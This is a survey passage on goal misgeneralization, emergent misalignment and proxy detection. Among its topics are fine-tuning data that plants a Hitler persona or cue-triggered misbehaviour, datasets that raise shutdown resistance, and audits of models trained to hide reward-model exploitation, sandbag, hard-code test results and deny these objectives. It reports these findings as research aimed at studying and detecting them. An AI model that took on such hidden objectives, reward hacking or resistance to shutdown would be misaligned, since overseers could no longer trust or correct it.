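Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to value being next to the wall.

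### Selecting levels by regret

Adding random coins is easy once somebody has noticed the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a way to find useful levels without knowing the proxy. Their method selects levels by regret, which is

regret = highest possible return in the level − the agent's return.

The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret if the cheese is there and high regret if it is elsewhere. The basic method works as follows:

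1. Generate some random levels and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. At other steps, train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.
4. Repeat. Levels that the agent has mastered lose their places to others.

A more advanced version also makes small random edits to stored levels, which produces more levels like them.

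A proxy goal may lower the average return too little for training to rule it out. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy leads to a lower return in only a share *α* of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most *α* on average. If training stops once the agent is within *ε* of the best average return, and *α* ≤ *ε*, it can stop with that agent. For example, if *α* is 0.001 and the agent fails completely on those levels, its average return is only 0.001 below the best possible. But its regret on those levels is 1, so training that minimises the highest regret would not stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within *ε* of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. This guarantee requires that the agent can observe everything about the level, although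 a weaker version holds when it cannot.

They tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separate the reward from the proxy between 0.001% and 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, needed quite a large share:

| Game | What earns the reward | Proxy | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | about 10% |
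| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | about 10% |

In the first game, all the regret-based methods worked when the share was 1%, and some worked at smaller shares. The best one combined level editing with an exact calculation of the highest possible return. It performed well in all three games at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. But the exact calculation needs an algorithm that can already solve the maze, and most real tasks have no equivalent algorithm.

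The practical alternative replaces the highest possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. This can make a level look mastered when the agent has never done well on it. In the game with keys and chests, level editing with this estimate did worse than random sampling, probably because the agent seldom got a high return by chance on levels with few chests.

Storing levels cannot help if no level ever appears that separates the intended goal from the wrong one, though editing levels can help if it creates such a level. The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels. A maze program can easily supply that, but people who judge a language model's answers may be least reliable in unusual cases.

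### Keeping both readings

Sometimes the training data does not show which goal the designers meant. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices were consistent with the training data, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

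*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from the company Aligned AI, introduces HappyFaces, a set of images of smiling and unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on them. In the labelled images, the expression and the word always agree, so the labels fit both a classifier of emotions and a classifier that reads the text, and a developer might have wanted either. Aligned AI proposes keeping both interpretations and asking a person which one is right.

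The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". It has to use these to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. A person could then label a single conflicting image to show which classifier the designers wanted. This would use the person's time better than labelling odd images one by one, because that label would settle all the other conflicts too. The benchmark scores only the two classifiers, not this labelling step.

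Mostly random behaviour can reach a score of 0.75. Two copies of a perfect text reader would also average 0.75, since they would get every word right and half the expressions. Aligned AI's best method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting, and averaged 0.903 as that share varied from 0 to 30%.

In the comments on the post, a reader asked how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier trains only on the words at the bottom and the other only on the faces at the top. Cropping would score well because the solver already knows what the two features are. One reply was to ask people not to cheat this way. Another commenter agreed that it would be cheating on a benchmark, but said that a customer buying a safety product would want it to contain as much knowledge of the task as possible. Aligned AI answered that the benchmark is a toy model of a tool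 to assist engineers who have such knowledge.

That answer solves only part of the problem, because even someone who does not crop the images knows there are exactly two readings to find. A real dataset may support dozens of readings, and the unlabelled data may contain no examples that distinguish the important ones.

### Insecure code and its controls

Narrow fine-tuning data can change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with answers that all contained insecure code, without any warning. In some conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

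They also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither seemed to cause broad misalignment, so the effect of the insecure code depended on the context in which the model learned to write it.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the second control had hidden the problem, at least in GPT-4.1. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both in the ordinary way and with wording that resembled the training data. For models trained on requests with a legitimate purpose, this wording mentioned preparing materials for a class. For the other insecure-code models, it asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

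| Model | Fine-tuning data | Ordinary wording | Wording like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Secure code | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

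Mixing in harmless chat nearly eliminated misalignment on the ordinary questions, but misalignment still appeared when a cue was present. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better but did not remove all of the misalignment. The result for legitimate purposes is less general, because GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording.

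Dubiński and colleagues made the cue easier to identify by generating a new dataset of recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it seem normal. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset from *Weird Generalization*, a later paper by Betley and colleagues. The dataset contained 90 distinctively formatted answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 harmless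 examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format.

The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them identified as Hitler nearly every time when given this instruction, but largely dropped the persona when given no instruction. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, which suggests that the models responded partly to the instruction's wording, not just its meaning.

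### Bird names and a user called Michael

*Weird Generalization* also describes a dataset in which every answer seems harmless. The user asks for a bird, and the model gives one of 208 names from a nineteenth-century book that are no longer in use. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these answers, behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century even outside the topic of birds. The effect was much weaker in models with publicly available weights.

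Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, produced a strong effect in two such models by adding harmless data. They put the name Michael before every request that received an archaic answer. The added examples had other users' names and only those bird names from the same book that are still in use. Trained on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 current examples raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

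The extra training alone does not explain this. In Gemma-3-4b, the other model, the rate reached 77.3% with 600 archaic examples in the mixture but only 7.7% with 100, although the total number of examples and the number of training steps were the same.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. Suppose a model predicts archaic behaviour by adding a contribution from the task, naming a bird, and one from the name Michael. The archaic examples always contain both cues, so any two contributions that add up to 1 fit the data. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favours the stronger cue. If the task's signal is three times as strong as the name's, ridge regression with a very small penalty gives them contributions of 0.9 and 0.1. A general question from Michael contains only the name, so the persona hardly appears. Adding examples with current bird names, where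 the task appears without Michael, pushes the task's contribution towards 0 and the name's towards 1.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier. Its training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, and correctly labelled images of other digits. The classifier labelled patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%.

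With coins placed at random in CoinRun, the end of the level no longer predicted the reward, so the coin became the reliable cue. Michael's name became the cue for archaic answers in a similar way, because the current bird names meant that the task no longer predicted them. Whether added data helps therefore depends on which cues it rules out, and a harmless dataset can strengthen another dataset's side effect. Testing a suspect dataset by training on it alone can also miss its effect in a mixture.

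### How far the comparison with a proxy goes

Some language model failures closely resemble a classifier learning a proxy. Murray and colleagues traced one in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. It had evidently linked the form of the question with a denial. When the researchers trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, the models denied true facts less often and still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

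The developers clearly wanted a model to reject false claims and accept true ones, so this case has an intended concept. Murray and colleagues point out that chatbot training often lacks one, because examples show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify where it should stop. The insecure-code dataset is even less like an ordinary proxy. Its answers about code do not determine what a model should say about gender roles or making money, and writing insecure code does not stand in for some good behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

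Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment nevertheless follows the training data closely. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from each model's best layer. But models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship of this kind. Converting datasets between advice and code while keeping their content also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

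Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Their results count against a persona that appears equally in every context, but a persona that depends on cues would fit both their results and those of Dubiński and colleagues.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a version of that idea in which a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, as well as local personas for particular instructions. They fine-tuned 120 models to show habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one fixed instruction. A habit tended to stay confined to its instruction if, before training, that instruction had produced activations far from the default (correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). This may help explain how the goblin habit in OpenAI's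 models spread beyond the Nerdy personality, though treating a distance between average activations as a difference in personas is an interpretation.

The theory led to a remedy that penalises changes in the model's behaviour under a chosen reference persona. Zhao and colleagues tried it on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The rate of reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains from training.

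In the stars and moons example, two rules fitted the training images equally well. It is less clear that training on insecure code leaves two such options in practice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a model may still exist, but changing the learning schedule may not be enough to reach it.

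### Predicting side effects from the data

Reading a dataset may not reveal that it is dangerous. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, and that turned out after release to have increased dishonesty. To study many such cases, the researchers searched automatically for small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. They found 6,575, of which 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tried. Most of the datasets contain only about 150 examples. Their effects are often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training on the same data.

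Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, because many datasets cause several behaviours. But 67% of the datasets in this test increased resistance to shutdown, so always giving that answer would have worked about as well as the researchers' guesses. A fairer comparison counts only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause. By that measure, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

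## Searching for proxies nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far, including counterfactual pairs and worst-group accuracy, require someone to think of a possible proxy first, such as the background, the hospital or the length of an answer. Searching preference data with sparse autoencoders is an exception. Other methods find possible proxies by examining which parts of an input affect the output, which patterns go with a label, or what the model gets wrong.

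### Grouping explanation maps

An explanation map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a model's output. One way to make such a map, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the model's score for a class and passes it back through the network until every pixel has a share. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j* in the next layer, neuron *i* receives

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *z*<sub>ij</sub>) × *R*<sub>j</sub>.

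A neuron with a relevance of 8 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1, for example, passes back 6 and 2.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) used these maps to compare two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. One was a neural network, and its maps centred on the horse and rider. The other was an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, and its maps often centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, this classifier's output changed from car to horse.

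Inspecting thousands of maps by hand takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and look for sets of maps with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of this network of links to decide how many sets there are. With *k* completely separate sets, the *k* smallest eigenvalues are zero, so a jump after the *k*th suggests *k* sets.
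5. Have a person look at each set and judge what the classifier was using.

SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four sets for the Fisher vector classifier. In two sets, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, the classifier mainly relied on the tag. In the third it mainly relied on the horse and rider, and in the fourth on hurdles and other riding equipment. SpRAy also exposed a proxy in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. Their program padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

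These discoveries don't show what fraction of proxies the method finds, because nobody knew how many there were. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes an example where the proxy was known. Half the images of the digit 0 were red and all other images were white, and the maps for the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting an intermediate result in two dimensions, where a person can see the clusters. But clustering can separate two strategies only if their maps look different, so a proxy spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's texture, may not form its own cluster.

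In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, developed a successor that can separate several spatial patterns in one dataset. It needs a named attribute, however, such as the patient's sex. Besides the model under audit, the researchers train a baseline model on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced, and a third model that predicts the attribute. They divide each image's three maps into squares and rank the squares by relevance. If *u*, *v* and *w* are the ranks for the audited, attribute and baseline models, they calculate

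*ρ* = corr(*u* − *û*, *v* − *v̂*),

where *û* and *v̂* are what a linear regression predicts from *w*. A high value means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same squares in a way the baseline does not explain. The method then sorts the squares' contributions to *ρ*, along with similar ones for the intended task, into eight recurring patterns.

In one experiment, sex predicted the presence of fluid around the lungs in 90% of the training X-rays. The patterns linked to sex were mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and those linked to the task were mostly in the lungs. Masking the squares linked to sex gave mixed evidence that a ResNet used them. Masks based on the recurring patterns narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 5.9 points, but random masks narrowed it by 5.7. Masks made separately for each image narrowed the gap by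 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random masks. Achara and colleagues suggest that auditors first use other methods to find candidate attributes and then examine them one at a time.

### Describing the sounds a classifier uses

A cluster of maps still needs someone to work out what it means. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, give most of this work to language models:

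1. Mask random tenths of a second in a clip and record how the classifier's output changes. From many such trials, estimate how much each moment matters.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Do this for 30 clips per class, and have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, have another language model condense the descriptions into five concepts that recur in this class and not in the others.
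5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six models agree on, and give the list to a person.

To test the method, the researchers chose five target sounds and paired each with another sound that often accompanies it. They trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the second sound, and another on target clips without it. Clips of the other classes never contained it. They counted the second sound as a learned proxy if the first classifier scored significantly worse on target clips without it. Each score was the average of the accuracy on target clips and the accuracy on all other clips.

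| Target and second sound | Score with the second sound | Score without it | Concepts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

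The classifiers learned four of the proxies, and the method clearly identified three of them. For the fourth, it produced only "continuous sound", though a person could have listened to the clips and recognised wind. One of the six audio-language models identified all four when used alone, but the researchers could tell it was the best only because they already knew the proxies.

The method never named a second sound that the classifier had not learned to use. This is limited evidence against false alarms because it comes only from the dog classifier and the five trained without a second sound. The scoring also ignored other misleading suggestions. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list included two false leads, "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think the models misidentified clipped music as beeps and dense applause as an explosion.

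### In the data, or in the model?

Like a partial-input baseline, a search of the data cannot show that the model uses what it finds. UNMASK, a method for text classifiers, tests that separately. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start with the data:

1. Show a language model batches of training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. It must write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
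2. Repair faulty code and merge duplicates.
3. Run the code on labelled examples, and keep patterns significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
4. Drop patterns so common under one label that they may define it, and patterns that predict the label poorly. Keep the ten best.

The second part tests the classifier:

5. Check whether it gives the associated label too often to examples that have the pattern but belong under another label.
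6. Have GPT-4o edit the pattern out while keeping the correct label, and have a second language model check the result.
7. Count the pattern as used if the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label.

For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the language model proposed 625 patterns, which the first part reduced to ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. These are five of the ten:

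| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after editing, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | First implies second | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
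| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The odds ratio measures the association in the data. Of the pairs with the negation pattern, 53% are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of nearly 3. The two models had the same training data, so their differences show that you can't tell from the data alone which proxies a model uses.

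Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that neither model passed the test for the pattern with the highest odds ratio. This does not establish that the models ignore the pattern. The average change of 7.4 points was slightly larger than for two patterns that BERT did use, but only 1% of contradictions contain this pattern, so the test probably had too few examples to reach significance.

In film reviews, the search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 testable patterns passed the second part. The researchers expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect, and the edits preserve that sentiment. But the result does not show that the classifier understands reviews, because a classifier that only looked words up in a list would also give the same answer if the edit replaced one listed word with another.

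In a dataset of toxic comments, both models passed the test for all ten patterns. One pattern was the use of insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which patterns are irrelevant to the intended concept. The other patterns included mentions of demographic groups. Without using the labels that the dataset's makers had given eight such groups, the search found six of them and missed men and women. This result is the closest UNMASK comes to measuring what share of proxies the search finds when nobody has planted them.

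Of the 100 edits the researchers checked, 94 kept the correct label. But an edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one of them. UNMASK also misses anything that a line of code cannot express, such as a topic or a writer's general style.

### Learning from the model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for proxies in the errors of an image classifier, without retraining it. They need its internal activations and a set of images with ordinary class labels:

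1. Take the images that the classifier assigns to one class and cut them into patches. Factorise the activations for these patches into a few concepts, such as ten, which can only be absent or present to some degree.
2. Collect the class members that the classifier missed and the other images that it wrongly included.
3. For each mistake, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the classifier's parameters unchanged.
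4. Record which concepts this step switches on or off.

A water bird that the classifier missed still looks like a water bird, so the missing evidence is probably the water. A land bird that it took for a water bird probably had water behind it. Correcting the first mistake should therefore switch the water concept on, and correcting the second should switch it off. A concept's score is

*S* = ½ (*E*<sub>missed</sub> + *E*<sub>included</sub>),

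where *E*<sub>missed</sub> is the share of missed images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. *E*<sub>included</sub> is the reverse for wrongly included images. If the step switches water on in 40 of 50 missed water birds and off in 12 of 20 wrongly included land birds, with no changes the other way, the score is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7.

On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 consistently came from patches that were mostly background. Removing these concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the classifier was evidently using the high-scoring concepts.

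The result for CelebA is less clear. Removing the high-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, but these concepts correlated only weakly with gender (0.16 on average), the proxy the researchers expected. The patches mostly showed the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender cues are too spread out for small patches to capture as one concept.

The threshold of 0.55 was chosen after seeing how the known background concepts scored. In networks trained on digits whose colour did not predict the label, no concept scored above 0.7, but any that scored between 0.55 and 0.7 could be false alarms. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, and a model that has memorised every speaker makes none on a random test set.

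### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain and see what changes, which requires a training run per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If a model has *n* training examples, removing example *z* changes its loss on a test example by approximately

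(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, which describes how the loss responds to each parameter, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A training example has a large influence if its loss is sensitive to the same parameters as the test example's loss. It has less influence if changing those parameters would sharply raise the average training loss. A positive value means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example helped.

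The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. Deep networks often violate the first assumption. For a network with a million parameters, *H* has a trillion entries, so in practice researchers approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) call influence functions in deep learning "fragile".

When the evidence for a weight is concentrated in one group of examples, the formula can be accurate for each example but far too low for the whole group. Suppose that a linear model has a weight for "this is speaker A", that all of A's recordings have the label 1, and that training slightly penalises large weights. With 160 recordings and a ridge penalty of 1, the weight is 160/161, or 0.994. The formula estimates that removing one recording would lower the weight by 1/161², or about 0.00004, which is almost exact.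 The estimates for all 160 recordings add up to 0.006, but removing them all would lower the weight to zero, because nothing else in the data supports it.

In the same model, one recording from a speaker with only ten recordings would have an estimated effect of 1/11², or 0.008, over 200 times as much. Small influences are therefore no evidence against a model depending on a frequent speaker. The ranking could still be informative, because only A's recordings have any influence on this weight. An auditor who checked who was speaking in the top-ranked recordings would notice that they were all A's, but would have to suspect speaker identity already to make that check.

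Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found the same limitation in experiments reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). When a model relied on a planted proxy and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, but the user had to choose a test image with the proxy to see this. The top-ranked images also tended to have the same label as the test image, which could reassure a user who did not know about the proxy.

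### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, the auditors do not know what the developers trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in 2025 in which Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to conceal this objective. Three of the teams detected it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had 52 hidden biases to find, and that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. It also describes a later exercise with models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, in which the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

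Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and provides 56 language models to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigates a model with ordinary chat and usually one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses. An audit succeeds if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool:

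| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with an auxiliary model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

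Without the auxiliary model, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat. Some models were also much harder to audit than others. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents, and audits of them succeeded 51.3% of the time across tools. The hardest had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of audits of those models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

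The agent did not have the training data, but some tools recovered traces of it. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 audits of two of these models.

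Even with good evidence, the agent did not always reach the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of such problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for the cheating. Honesty steering also produced false confessions, and the agent wasted effort on those.

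Kocher and colleagues compare a fine-tuned language model with the model it came from, without choosing questions to ask:

1. Run both models on ordinary web text.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the fine-tuned model's score.
3. List the tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and give the most frequent ones to the auditor.

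One pass of this method produced tokens related to about a third of the 52 planted biases. A version that groups tokens was tested on another model, fine-tuned on false claims about baking and about comments in computer code. It found one group about cakes, another about code, and a third made up almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the artificial documents used for fine-tuning. Planting a behaviour can therefore leave traces that a naturally learned proxy might not. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose less directly.

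### Do the new methods answer the 2022 critique?

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation maps, influence rankings and concept methods. Concept methods measure how much a prediction depends on a feature that the user defines. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal classifiers. On images that contained the tag, the maps highlighted it when the classifier relied on it. But they also tended to highlight it when the classifier did not, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence of reliance. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

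They then asked 200 people to rate classifiers of dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers told some about possible proxies and left the others to notice for themselves. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Model with a proxy, not told | Normal model, told | Model with a proxy, told |
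|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, maps and concepts lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. The explanations may have raised doubts, but only people who knew about possible proxies and used the concept method rejected the model. Another 2022 paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown proxies after all.

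The 2026 methods partly address this critique. The audio method produces a list of words, so its users do not have to spot a pattern in maps. UNMASK checks each suspected feature by editing it out, and removing a suspected concept from a classifier's activations is a similar check. These checks help with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, because a highlighted feature no longer counts as evidence by itself.

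It is less certain that the new methods find proxies nobody expects. The audio researchers planted their proxies, and the image researchers used datasets with known ones. UNMASK used natural data, but several of the patterns it found in MNLI, including negation, were already well known, and the language model that proposed them may have learned about them from published papers. The blurred background also remains hard to detect, because a method that describes its findings in words or cuts an image into patches may miss a subtle change in image quality.

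AuditBench comes closest to auditing a model without any warning, because its agent did not know which behaviour to look for. But the agent knew that one had been planted and had ten guesses, and it still failed in 42% of audits with the best tool. Every model it audited had a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

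## What happens when the composition is changed

If a skew in the training data caused a model to learn a proxy, removing the skew and retraining should make the model rely on the proxy less. Changing the composition therefore tests the diagnosis causally and may also repair the model. Zech and colleagues equalised the prevalence of pneumonia in training data from two hospitals, and their network then did about as well at a third hospital as at those two.

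Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran a more controlled version, training a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph had four planted proxies: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each proxy matched the label 95% of the time. The network was 99.2% accurate on similar images but 0% accurate on the worst group. Alavi then retrained it 16 times, randomising a different combination of proxies each time. Randomised proxies had an average measured influence of 0.10 on the output, compared with 5.27 for those left in place. With all four randomised, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%. Most of the remaining errors probably reflect the difficulty of the task, since a network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone.

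### Dropping, repeating and adding examples

A team can't randomise hair colour in existing photographs, so with real data it has to drop, repeat or add examples. Each combination of label and irrelevant feature forms a group. Subsampling randomly drops examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting by group keeps all the examples but draws those from small groups more often. A team can also add counter-examples by collecting or creating more cases in which the proxy gives the wrong answer.

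The table shows all three applied to CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the proxy is gender. The original counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Original images | After subsampling | Draws per pass after reweighting | After adding blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 1,387 | about 40,700 | 22,880 |
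| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | about 40,700 | 21,361 |
| Other women | 71,629 | 1,387 | about 40,700 | 71,629 |
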